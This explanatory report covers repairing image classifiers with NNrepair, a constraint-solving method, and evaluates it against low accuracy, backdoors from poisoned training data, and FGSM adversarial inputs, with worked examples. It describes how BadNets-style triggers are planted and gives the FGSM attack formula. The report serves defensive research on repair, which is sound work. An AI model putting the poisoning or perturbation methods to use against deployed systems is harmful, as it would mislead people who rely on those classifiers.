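# Repairing neural networks against poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and low accuracy: can one method do all three?

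## Three ways a trained classifier fails, and why each has its own remedy

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it stops a given misbehaviour but otherwise behaves as before, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals or a photographed road sign to "stop" or "speed limit". A classifier can go wrong because somebody poisoned its training data, because somebody makes small deliberate changes to its inputs, or because it is not accurate enough. Researchers have mostly treated these as separate problems. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) ran one repair procedure on all three, and wrote that no related technique had done so, though some potentially could.

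A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so on any given input some neurons are on and the rest are off. The last layer has one output per class, and the network picks the class with the largest output. Training adjusts the weights step by step on labelled examples to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Developers then test the network on labelled examples kept out of training. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly.

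One of the networks that Usman and colleagues repair has 15 layers and 890,000 trainable parameters. That is small by present standards, but nothing in those parameters looks like a faulty line of code that a programmer could find and correct.

### Low clean accuracy

The simplest failure happens without an attacker. A network gets ordinary inputs wrong because it had too few training examples of some kind, or because training left part of it badly fitted. Usman and colleagues use two classifiers for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. On the 10,000 test digits, one is 96.34% accurate and the other 98.89%, which means 366 and 111 mistakes. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 81.04% accurate, so it gets nearly one picture in five wrong.

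When the problem is low accuracy, the defender is the developer, who has the training set and a list of examples that the network misclassifies. The usual remedy is more training on better data. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collects 36 published methods for correcting wrong predictions and tests 16 of them under one experimental set-up. The methods it calls model-level look for the fault in the data or the training process. For example, DeepRepair captures the visual style of the failing images, generates more images in that style and trains the network further on them. HUDD groups failing images by heat maps of the network's internal activity, then picks similar images for retraining. Other methods change a single layer, or only the weights of a few suspect neurons.

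Model-level methods improved correctness most in that comparison. None of the sixteen methods compared gave the best correction while also raising accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct predictions. Success here means higher clean accuracy on test inputs not used in the repair.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by poisoned training data, that makes a network give the attacker's label when a trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, receives a set of weights, and accepts them only if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that reaches that threshold on data he has never seen, but gives his chosen label to any input with the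 trigger.

A malicious trainer picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger onto copies of them, gives the copies the label he wants, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. On MNIST, one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in real digits. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. Error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, so a validation set of clean images will not catch the attack. In every case, at least 99.91% of the triggered digits got the attacker's label.

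They then moved to American road signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The networks read between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy stayed within three points of the honest network's 90.0%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

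Gu and colleagues found that their backdoored road-sign networks had groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present, so altering a few neurons might remove a backdoor. They also took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they started from a network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining on clean data had therefore weakened the backdoor, but a good part of it remained.

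The defender has much less to work with than the developer of a network that is merely inaccurate. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case. The network is already trained or deployed, the original data may be unavailable, and the defender has a limited amount of trusted clean data. He usually has no example of the trigger. Repair methods work within these limits. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a candidate trigger from the network and uses it to remove the backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that clean inputs barely activate, then trains the remaining network a little further. Researchers judge such repairs by whether they lower the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs that get the attacker's label) without reducing clean accuracy.

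Usman and colleagues poison 600 training images and draw the failing inputs for the repair from those same images. Their defender therefore starts with triggered images and their correct labels, which makes the repair easier. Their result may not extend to a defender who has only clean data.

"Poisoning" also covers a good deal more than backdoors. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, sort poisoning attacks by their aim:

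- Availability poisoning degrades the whole model. An attacker might fill spam messages with words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them starts blocking good messages.
- Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.
- Backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to act twice, once on the training data and again on the input at the time of use.

Availability poisoning is usually easy to notice because it lowers accuracy on any ordinary test. The remedies that Vassilev and colleagues list for it, such as filtering the training set or using a more robust training algorithm, are applied before or during training. After training, repairing a network damaged in this way is the same problem as repairing any other inaccurate network. Most repair papers that discuss poisoned data, including the one by Usman and colleagues, test only backdoors. Their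 successes against triggers leave open how the same procedures would perform on a network trained on, say, randomly wrong labels.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. Nobody has tampered with the network itself, and the attacker acts only once it is in use. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models, in contrast to the backdoors they plant themselves.

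Why should an honest and accurate network have such bugs? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave too much like linear functions. Take one neuron that computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs. If an attacker adds a small change η to x, the sum moves by w·η. Suppose that no single input value may change by more than ε. The most damaging choice pushes every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum then moves by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, changing one pixel moves the sum by about 0.005, while changing all of them in concert moves it by 3.92. (Other researchers suspect that networks rely on features that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human eye; Vassilev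 and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation.)

For a whole network, the sign of the weight gives way to the sign of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and L the network's loss. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether each response is positive or negative. The attacker gets the gradient from one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, so the attack takes very little computation.

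The size of the attack, ε, is the most that any single input value may change. FGSM changes every pixel that has a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph classifier's answer with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Usman and colleagues use an ε of 0.05, which on the same scale would be about 13 grey levels out of 255. Resistance at 0.05 is no evidence of resistance at 0.25. FGSM also takes only one step, whereas later attacks such as projected gradient descent take many and are harder to withstand.

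Adding random noise to the training images does little to protect against adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, while the attacker's changes all shift it in the same direction.

Unlike the victim of a backdoor, a defender against adversarial inputs can generate any number of inputs that the network gets wrong and label them correctly, because a slightly altered 7 is still a 7. The usual remedy, adversarial training, uses this by repeatedly generating adversarial examples against the current network and training on them, which usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Success is measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack of a stated kind and size.

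### Why the remedies grew up apart

| | Low clean accuracy | Backdoor | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too little or unsuitable training data; badly fitted layers or neurons | Relabelled training images with a trigger | Near-linear response to many small, coordinated changes |
| Attacker | None | Acts in training, and again at use by showing the trigger | Acts at use only |
| What the defender holds | Training data and misclassified examples | The network and a small trusted clean set, usually without the trigger | The network, training data and as many attacked inputs as he cares to make |
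| Usual remedy | Further training on added or selected data | Trigger reconstruction, pruning, fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
| Measure of success | Higher clean accuracy | Lower attack success rate, clean accuracy kept | Higher robust accuracy, clean accuracy kept |

The remedies differ largely because of the data available to the defender. A method that relies on failing inputs has no examples to work from if the defender has never seen the backdoor's trigger. Pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs is a reasonable defence against a backdoor, but there is no obvious reason why it should make an inaccurate network more accurate.

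Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved adversarial examples, because people build networks to detect particular properties of an input and treat that input differently. The two attacks also change images differently. The ε limit applies to every pixel, whereas a yellow square changes a few pixels by a great deal. A network could therefore be perfectly stable within the ε limit and still misclassify images that contain the square.

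Academic habit also played a part. A security survey and a software survey each leave out the other's main problem. The security survey, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes plain inaccuracy because it arises without an adversary. The software survey, by You and colleagues, excludes backdoor repair on the ground that it would need its own metrics and benchmarks, and 72% of the methods it collected come from software engineering and formal methods venues.

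Each of the three failures can be written down as a list of inputs that the network gets wrong, with the correct answers, so a common procedure might repair all three. Methods have already been applied to failures they weren't designed for. You et al. note that CARE, a search-based method, was designed for backdoors and unfairness, and that other researchers later showed it could correct ordinary wrong predictions.

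### What counts as a repair

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a definition general enough for the purpose. Let f be the trained network, let V(f) be a number that measures how badly it violates some desired property, and let Acc(f) be its clean accuracy. A repair has to produce a new network f' such that

V(f') ≤ τ and Acc(f') ≥ Acc(f) − ε_acc

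where τ is the largest violation that the user will accept and ε_acc is the largest loss of clean accuracy. (The symbol has nothing to do with the ε of FGSM.) Suppose that a backdoored network has a clean accuracy of 98%, and that the user sets τ at 5% and the tolerance at two points. The repair succeeds if at most one triggered image in twenty still gets the attacker's label and clean accuracy is no lower than 96%.

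For both kinds of attack, Sun and colleagues define V as the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the network assigns to a target class t. This measure is fairly lenient, because it falls when the network stops classifying a triggered stop sign as a speed limit, even if it now classifies it as a warning sign. Usman and colleagues count correct answers on triggered images, which is stricter. Plain FGSM has no target class, so the natural V for that attack is one minus robust accuracy.

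The definition also does not specify which attacked inputs go into V. They may be generated once against f and reused on f', or generated anew against f'. For adversarial examples, this choice can determine whether a repair counts as successful, because a small change in the weights may stop the old examples from working without making new ones any harder to find.

Low accuracy fits the scheme awkwardly. If V is the share of ordinary inputs that the network misclassifies, then V(f) is 1 − Acc(f), and any network that lowers V automatically meets the second condition. A backdoor repair can succeed despite losing a point of clean accuracy if the attack success rate falls a lot, but an accuracy repair must correct the network's output on more ordinary inputs than it makes wrong. Sun and colleagues test their method on backdoors, adversarial inputs and unfairness, but not on low accuracy.

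### Three meanings of "one method"

The claim that one method handles all three failures can mean quite different things, so this report assesses each proposed method below against three possible meanings.

The weakest version of the claim that one method can do all three is that the same procedure can be run once per failure, producing a different network each time. Usman and colleagues set out to show this. Their backdoored network, their network under FGSM attack and their inaccurate network each have their own failing inputs and test set, and for each case they report whichever layer and settings worked best. A shared procedure is useful to an engineer, who has one tool to learn instead of three. But this claim can be supported without measuring whether the network that has lost its backdoor can resist FGSM, so the engineer still wouldn't know whether it can.

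A much stronger claim is that one repaired network, f', resists all three failures. The same weights must then give a low attack success rate on triggered inputs, high robust accuracy and better clean accuracy than f. Running a shared procedure three times in a row does not guarantee this. Each run may change weights that an earlier run set, and it protects only the behaviour covered by its passing inputs, which are the correctly classified examples that the repair must not break.

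In the remaining meaning, the procedure does not need to be told which failure is present. Somebody who gives a repair tool 600 images with a white square in the corner has already diagnosed the failure. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tests an automated agent without that help, though on deployment faults in vision models, such as flipped kernels or a rotated input, and not on attacks. When told that a fault existed, the agent repaired 41 of 42 runs. In a harder test, it did not know whether there was a fault, a fifth of the models had none, and some had two. The agent left all six healthy models alone and did not lower accuracy in any run. It wrongly reported that four faults were absent, which had lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.6 points, although by examining statistics of the weights it found others that had lowered accuracy by only about a point.

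Backdoors would be a harder test of blind repair. The single-pixel backdoors that Gu and colleagues planted lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.17 points, so a procedure triggered by a drop in accuracy would have almost nothing to detect.

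## How constraint solving turns failing inputs into new weights

NNrepair, the method that Usman and colleagues applied to all three problems, adapts an idea from automatic program repair. A repair tool for ordinary software finds a suspicious expression in the code, replaces it with an unknown, and solves for a value that makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. NNrepair does the same with weights. The user supplies a trained classifier, some failing inputs with their correct labels, and some passing inputs. NNrepair then computes small changes to a few weights that correct the classifier's outputs on the failing inputs and preserve them on the passing ones. All the changes are in one layer, either the last or an inner one. Usman and colleagues think repairs across several layers are possible, but expect them to scale less well.

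Their paper explains the method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

N0 = ReLU(−x0 + 2·x1) and N1 = ReLU(0.5·x0 + x1)

N2 = ReLU(2·N0 − 1.5·N1) and N3 = ReLU(−0.5·N0 + 3·N1)

y0 = −1.5·N2 + 2·N3 and y1 = 2.5·N2 + 1.5·N3

The network's answer is class 0 if y0 is greater than y1, and class 1 otherwise. It gets the first four of these inputs right and the fifth wrong:

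| Input [x0, x1] | N0 | N1 | N2 | N3 | Class given | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 = [1, 1] | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = [0, 1] | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 = [1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 = [−1, 1] | 3 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X4 = [1.5, 2] | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.875 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

X4 represents an ordinary error, the kind that too little training might cause. The network misclassifies it only because both outputs are exactly 12.6875 and a tie counts as class 1.

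### A standard of correct behaviour for an inner layer

At the last layer, a repair must make the output for the correct class the largest. Inner layers have no labels, so it is unclear what value N2, for example, should have on X4. One could require only that the final answer be right, but the solver would then have to account for every later layer, and Usman and colleagues expected this to produce an unmanageable number of constraints.

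They use activation patterns instead. An activation pattern assigns a status, on or off, to some of the neurons in a layer. An input satisfies the pattern if each of those neurons has its assigned status. In the small network, N2 is off and N3 is on for both passing inputs of class 0, so the pattern for class 0 is (off, on). X4 belongs in class 0, but it turns both neurons on.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) used decision trees to learn such patterns, since a layer of several hundred neurons is too large to search by eye. They ran many inputs through a network and recorded, for each input, which neurons in a layer were on and which class the network predicted. A decision-tree algorithm then split the inputs by whether one neuron was on or off, split the resulting groups by another neuron, and so on until the inputs in each group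 mostly shared a prediction. The sequence of on/off states that leads to such a group is a candidate pattern.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs and two neurons. Two inputs have the statuses (on, off), and the network puts both in class 1. One input has (off, on) and goes to the other class. The last two have (on, on), but the network puts only one of them in class 1, so that path is impure and the method discards it. That leaves (on, off) as the pattern for class 1. They rank the surviving patterns by support, the number of inputs that satisfy them. NNrepair learns patterns for correct classification in the same way and uses the one with the highest support for each class.

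Such a pattern summarises the data and may have exceptions elsewhere. A solver can sometimes prove that every possible input satisfying a pattern gets the same class, but the proof takes a lot of computation, and NNrepair relies on patterns that are only known to hold on the data. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which describes the current version of the pattern-learning tool, reports results for a few example rules on MNIST digits. One rule for the digit 2 specifies whether each of 15 neurons in a layer of 32 is on or off. Of the test images that satisfy it, 94.66% are correctly recognised 2s (its precision), but only 18.44% of all correctly recognised 2s satisfy it (its recall). A rule for the digit 5, which uses numerical thresholds instead of on and off, has 100% precision and 78.18% recall.

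NNrepair's patterns had an average support of between 1,013 and 2,502 images per class, out of about 6,000. Most images in a typical class therefore do not follow the pattern used as the standard for that class, yet many of them are still classified correctly. This means a repair could correct a failing input without making it satisfy the pattern.

### Choosing the weights to change

The pattern also tells NNrepair which neurons to suspect. Let σ_C be the pattern for class C, and let X be a failing input whose correct class is C. A neuron N in that layer counts as faulty if

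σ_C lists N as on but N(X) ≤ 0, or σ_C lists N as off but N(X) > 0.

In the example, N2 should be off on X4 but has the value 0.875, so N2 is faulty and N3 is not. In experiments on real classifiers, this rule picked out between one and ten neurons. No pattern is needed at the last layer, where the suspect neuron is the output for the correct class.

A single neuron can have a great many incoming weights. In the inner layers that Usman and colleagues repaired, each neuron had 400 or 576 in the MNIST networks and 1,600 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the last layers, each had 100 or 128 in the MNIST networks and 512 in the CIFAR-10 network. They give each incoming connection, or edge, a score:

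Score = (mean of |N_i(X)·w_i| over failing inputs) − (mean of |N_i(X)·w_i| over passing inputs)

Here w_i is the weight on the edge and N_i(X) is the value of the neuron the edge starts from. An edge scores highly if the values it carries are larger in magnitude on the failing inputs than on the passing ones.

N2 has two incoming edges. The edge from N0 carries 2.5 × 2 = 5 on X4 and an average of 3 on the four passing inputs, so its score is 2. The edge from N1 carries 2.75 × 1.5 = 4.125 on X4 and an average of 1.3125 on the passing inputs, so its score is 2.81. NNrepair therefore selects the edge from N1.

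The score finds a weight that can correct the failure with relatively little disturbance elsewhere, but that weight may not be the one causing the failure. Changing the selected weight, from N1 to N2, by δ moves N2 by 2.75δ on X4 but by no more than 1.5δ on any passing input. This weight is negative, so on X4 its edge contributes −4.125 and already pushes N2 towards off, which is where it should be. The edge from N0 keeps N2 on, but the score misses this because it uses absolute values.

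### Turning weights into unknowns

NNrepair next adds an unknown correction, δ, to each selected weight. The value of a suspect neuron N on an input X becomes

N(X) = Σ (w_i + δ_i)·N_i(X) + Σ w_j·N_j(X) + b

where the first sum runs over the selected edges, the second over the remaining edges, and b is the bias. (This is the value before the ReLU is applied.)

Usman and colleagues obtain these expressions by concolic execution, a software-testing technique whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The program runs on an actual input, while the tool also keeps a formula for any value that depends on an unknown. The software comes from *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), and it translates a network into a Java program and runs it in Symbolic PathFinder, an existing analysis tool for Java. The translation makes established tools available, but they are slow. Classifying 100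 CIFAR-10 images took 0.1 seconds in the original format and 32 minutes in NeuroSPF. The tool's developers also warn that symbolic execution of a whole network, with every input unknown, will probably not scale.

NNrepair avoids most of that difficulty by changing only one layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so every N_i(X) in the formula is a known number and the neuron's value is a linear function of the δs. If the weights in two successive layers were unknown, the formula would contain products of unknowns, and whether a ReLU was on or off could depend on them.

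NNrepair then sets constraints on the repaired layer. For an inner layer, each faulty neuron must be above zero on every input used in the repair if the pattern lists it as on, and at or below zero if the pattern lists it as off. For the last layer, the output for the correct class must be greater than every other output. NNrepair passes these constraints, with limits that keep the δs small, to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. Z3 either finds δs that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. In the experiments, solving took less than a minute per class and generating the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes, although Usman and colleagues note that the inputs could be processed in parallel.

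### An ordinary error

For X4, the pattern for class 0 requires N2 to be off:

2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 = 0.875 + 2.75δ ≤ 0

so δ must be at most about −0.318. The two passing inputs of class 0 must also keep N2 off. For X0 this means −0.25 + 1.5δ ≤ 0, or δ ≤ 0.167, and for X2 it means δ ≤ 1.5. Neither adds anything to what X4 already demands. (The constraint printed for X2 uses −1 for N0, which should be zero because that neuron is off. The mistake loosens a limit that was not binding anyway.)

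The paper's solution is δ = −0.4, which changes the weight from −1.5 to −1.9. The sum that enters N2 on X4 is now −0.225, so N2 is off. N3 is still 7. The outputs are therefore y0 = 2 × 7 = 14.0 and y1 = 1.5 × 7 = 10.5, and the network correctly answers 0. (The paper's table prints 13.3 for y0, which is what a weight of 1.9 instead of 2 would give. The class is the same either way.)

The pattern required a much bigger change than was necessary to correct the error. X4 was an exact tie, so any reduction in N2 would have moved it into class 0, and a δ of −0.01 would have been enough.

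These constraints do not include X1 and X3, the passing inputs of class 1, but both lie far enough from the boundary to keep their class. On X1, for instance, y1 falls from 9.25 to 8.25 while y0 rises from 0.25 to 0.85.

### An adversarial error

The second failing input is X5 = [0.6, 1], whose correct class is 1. Usman and colleagues present it as a typical adversarial case because it is X1 = [0, 1] with one coordinate changed. A change of 0.6 is large for inputs of this size, but it works as an illustration. In the network with the repaired weight, this input gives N2 = 0.33 and N3 = 3.2. As a result, y0 is 5.905 and y1 is 5.625, so the network misclassifies the input as 0.

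Inner-layer repair cannot help here. X5 turns on both N2 and N3, as X1 does, so comparing its behaviour with that of a correctly classified input reveals no faulty neuron. According to the paper's general description, a misclassified input will not satisfy the pattern for its correct class, but X5 does in the paper's own example.

NNrepair therefore goes to the last layer, where y1 is the suspect. X4 now counts as a passing input. The edge from N2 to y1 scores −2.75 and the edge from N3 scores 0.45, so the correction goes on the edge from N3:

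2.5 × 0.33 + (1.5 + δ) × 3.2 = 5.625 + 3.2δ > 5.905

This requires δ to be greater than 0.0875. It must also be below 0.5 to keep X0, X2 and X4 in class 0, because neuron N2 is off on those inputs, so y0 is 2·N3 and y1 is (1.5 + δ)·N3. The paper's solution is δ = 0.1, which raises y1 on X5 to 5.945, just above y0.

Working through all six inputs confirms that the others keep their classes. Each cell gives y0, y1 and the resulting class:

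| Input | Correct class | Original network | N1→N2 weight changed to −1.9 | N3→y1 weight also changed to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 0 | 8, 6: class 0 | 8, 6: class 0 | 8, 6.4: class 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 0.25, 9.25: class 1 | 0.85, 8.25: class 1 | 0.85, 8.45: class 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 3, 2.25: class 0 | 3, 2.25: class 0 | 3, 2.4: class 0 |
| X3 | 1 | −7.875, 13.125: class 1 | −7.575, 12.625: class 1 | −7.575, 12.625: class 1 |
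| X4 | 0 | 12.6875, 12.6875: class 1 (wrong) | 14, 10.5: class 0 | 14, 11.2: class 0 |
| X5 | 1 | 5.125, 6.925: class 1 | 5.905, 5.625: class 0 (wrong) | 5.905, 5.945: class 1 |

The last row shows that the first repair made the network misclassify X5, which the original network had classified correctly by a fairly comfortable margin. The paper does not mention this. The repair used only inputs of class 0, so its constraints did not protect the area around X1. A smaller change would have worked for both inputs, since any δ between about −0.346 and −0.318 corrects X4 and leaves X5 in class 1. But NNrepair only keeps δ within limits, and −0.4 satisfied every constraint.

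The second repair corrects X5 but undoes little of the damage that the first repair did around it. Suppose that x0 rises from zero, starting at X1, while x1 stays at 1. The original network switches to class 0 when x0 reaches 0.75. After the first repair it switches at about 0.578, and after the second at about 0.603. The finished network therefore classifies [0.6, 1] correctly but puts [0.61, 1] in class 0, whereas the original put it in class 1. Solving for a particular adversarial input corrects that input but very few of the inputs near it.

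### One expert for each class

The small network has two classes, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten. Usman and colleagues considered it too difficult to solve for all the classes at once, so they solve for each class separately. They take failing inputs that belong to the class, solve for the δs, and apply the δs to a copy of the original network. They call this modified copy an expert for that class, so a digit classifier has ten experts.

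For last-layer repair, each expert comes from a very small problem with five failing inputs, five passing inputs and five adjustable weights. In the two attack cases, up to 100 additional passing inputs come from the clean training set. Usman and colleagues found that smaller numbers might not improve the network, while larger ones often left the solver with no solution. More inputs would be expected to cause this because each one adds constraints. It is less clear why more adjustable weights would, since the solver could always set the extra δs to zero.

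Inner-layer repair uses more data. NNrepair also learns patterns for misclassification and selects the failing inputs that satisfy them, so that the errors it repairs have something in common. It adds passing inputs that satisfy the pattern for correct classification, using 100 more passing inputs than failing ones. It can adjust only the 10% of weights with the highest scores.

The expert for the digit 7 is repaired using only 7s that the original network misclassified, so the repair only pushes it towards answering 7. It recognises more of the true 7s than the original network did, which raises its recall, but it also tends to label other digits as 7s, which may lower its precision. NNrepair therefore uses each expert only for decisions about its own class.

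One way to use the experts is to run all ten on every image and note which of them recognise their own class. If none does, the original network's answer stands, and if exactly one does, its answer wins. Suppose, though, that the expert for 1 and the expert for 7 both claim an image. The paper offers three ways to settle it:

- The naive strategy goes back to the original network's answer.
- The confidence strategy compares the first expert's output for 1 with the second expert's output for 7, and takes the larger.
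- The voting strategy counts how many of the other experts label the image 1 and how many label it 7.

The "repaired network" is then an ensemble of ten networks that share all the computation before the repaired layer. Last-layer experts therefore add little running time, but a full set of inner-layer experts made one MNIST classifier nearly eight times slower.

The merged strategy avoids this by combining the experts into one network. At the last layer, each expert changes only the weights leading into its own output, so no two experts change the same weight and NNrepair can apply all the changes together. At an inner layer, several experts may set the same weight to different values, so NNrepair averages their δs.

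Merging can break the solver's guarantees. A last-layer solution guarantees the correct class for every input used to find it, provided that the other outputs don't change. In the example, X5 is in class 1 by a margin of only 0.04. If an expert for class 0 raised the weight from N3 to y0 by as little as 0.05, y0 would rise to 6.065 and X5 would be misclassified again. Averaging has a similar problem, since the average of two values that each satisfy a different set of constraints may satisfy neither set. Even before merging, inner-layer repair guarantees only that the inputs satisfy the pattern, which makes the correct class likely but not certain.

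NNrepair can also filter the experts before it combines them. It computes each expert's F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for a precision of P and a recall of R, and keeps only the experts that score higher than the original network on the training data. An expert that finds a few more 7s by labelling many 1s as 7s fails this test. If every expert fails, the original network stays unchanged. Usman and colleagues found that no combination was best in every case, and they advise users to try them all on a separate validation set.

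### Why the cause of the failure does not matter

The calculations do not distinguish between X4, which represents an ordinary mistake, and X5, which represents an adversarial one. Computing the edge score requires knowing which inputs fail and which pass, and writing the constraints requires the correct labels. A digit 3 with a white square in the corner, which a backdoored network classifies as a 7, would enter the calculations in the same way, as a failing input with the label 3. Usman and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the poison because it uses only information about correct and incorrect classification.

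NNrepair's claim to generality rests entirely on the user's choice of failing inputs, which determines which failure it repairs. The algorithm has no component specific to triggers or to perturbations of size ε. The failing inputs are ordinary training images for low accuracy, poisoned images for poisoning, and FGSM-altered images for adversarial attacks. The passing inputs are correctly classified training images and, for the two attacks, correctly classified attacked images as well.

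The mathematics would allow a user to put all three kinds of failing input into one list and solve for a single set of weights. Usman and colleagues did not try this. Their solver often failed to find a solution when they used more than a few inputs per class, and a mixed list would add constraints from three sources.

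## What constraint-based repair achieved in each of the three cases

The results that Usman and colleagues published in 2021 were very uneven across the three cases. NNrepair corrected about half of the errors that a backdoor caused in a digit classifier, but it was much less effective against adversarial inputs generated with FGSM and barely improved ordinary accuracy.

### Separate networks for separate failures

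Usman and colleagues poisoned 600 images in each training set, about 1% of the total, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. When the square is present, the poisoned digit classifier outputs 7 and the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier outputs "horse". For the adversarial case, they applied FGSM with ε = 0.05 to all the training and test images. They measured the repair on the attacked test images, which they had generated before the repair rather than against the repaired network.

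Judging by the starting accuracies, Usman and colleagues repaired six networks. Four classify digits: a weaker and a stronger one for the accuracy case, one with a backdoor, and one for the FGSM case. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the accuracy and FGSM cases have identical training and test accuracies, so they are presumably the same network, but the team repaired it separately for each purpose. The experiments therefore support "one method" only in the weakest sense, that the same procedure can be run separately for each failure.

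The table gives the best result for each case, with changes in percentage points:

| Failure | Network | Layer and way of combining experts | Accuracy on the targeted inputs | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | MNIST | Last, confidence | 10.38% → 55.94% | +45.56 | −3.11 |
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Last, merged | 15.89% → 19.66% | +3.77 | −0.61 |
| FGSM | MNIST | Last, merged | 28.37% → 38.77% | +10.40 | −3.14 |
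| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | Inner, merged (main text) | 35.96% → 36.30% | +0.34 | −0.07 |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | Inner, confidence (appendix) | 35.96% → 37.96% | +2.00 | −0.45 |
| Low accuracy | MNIST, weaker | Inner, voting | 96.34% → 96.54% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Low accuracy | MNIST, stronger | Inner, merged | 98.89% → 98.91% | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Low accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Last, all ways equal | 81.04% → 81.20% | +0.16 | +0.16 |

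CIFAR-10 has two FGSM rows because the main text understates the result. Usman and colleagues give +0.34 as the best gain in the main text, but one table in their appendix lists +1.80 and +1.62 for repairs that also used 10 or 50 ordinary passing inputs. The detailed results include a still higher accuracy, 37.96%, for a repair with no ordinary passing inputs. These three higher results all come from the confidence strategy, and the repairs lowered clean accuracy by between 0.33 and 0.45 points. The omission looks like an oversight. Even the corrected gain is only two points, and the repaired network still misclassifies 62% of the attacked images.

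### How much of the damage was repaired

The backdoored digit classifier starts at 10.38% accuracy because 1,028 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set are sevens. A network that answers 7 to every triggered image would get only those right, scoring 10.28%. The backdoor was therefore working almost perfectly before the repair, and nearly all of the correct answers were for actual sevens.

After the repair, the network is right on 5,594 triggered images. Even if these include every seven, it is right on 4,566 of the 8,972 other digits, or 51%. Usman and colleagues report only the number of correct answers, so it is unclear how often the network still wrongly answers seven. The square in the corner still lowers the repaired network's accuracy by about 40 points, from 95.52% on clean images. The repair also lowered clean accuracy by 3.11 points, which would exceed the two-point tolerance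 in the earlier example of a repair definition.

Horses make up 1,000 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set, so a perfect backdoor that made the network label every image a horse would give 10% accuracy. The actual figure was 15.89%, which means the backdoor failed on a small share of images even before the repair. The network is also rather poor, with 96.97% accuracy in training and 72.26% on clean test images.

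A fair way to compare the attack cases is by the share of lost accuracy that the repair recovered. The backdoored digit classifier scored 98.63% on clean images and 10.38% on triggered ones, and NNrepair recovered 52% of that 88.25-point gap. It recovered 15% for FGSM on MNIST, 7% for the backdoor on CIFAR-10 and, using the better figure from the appendix, 4% for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

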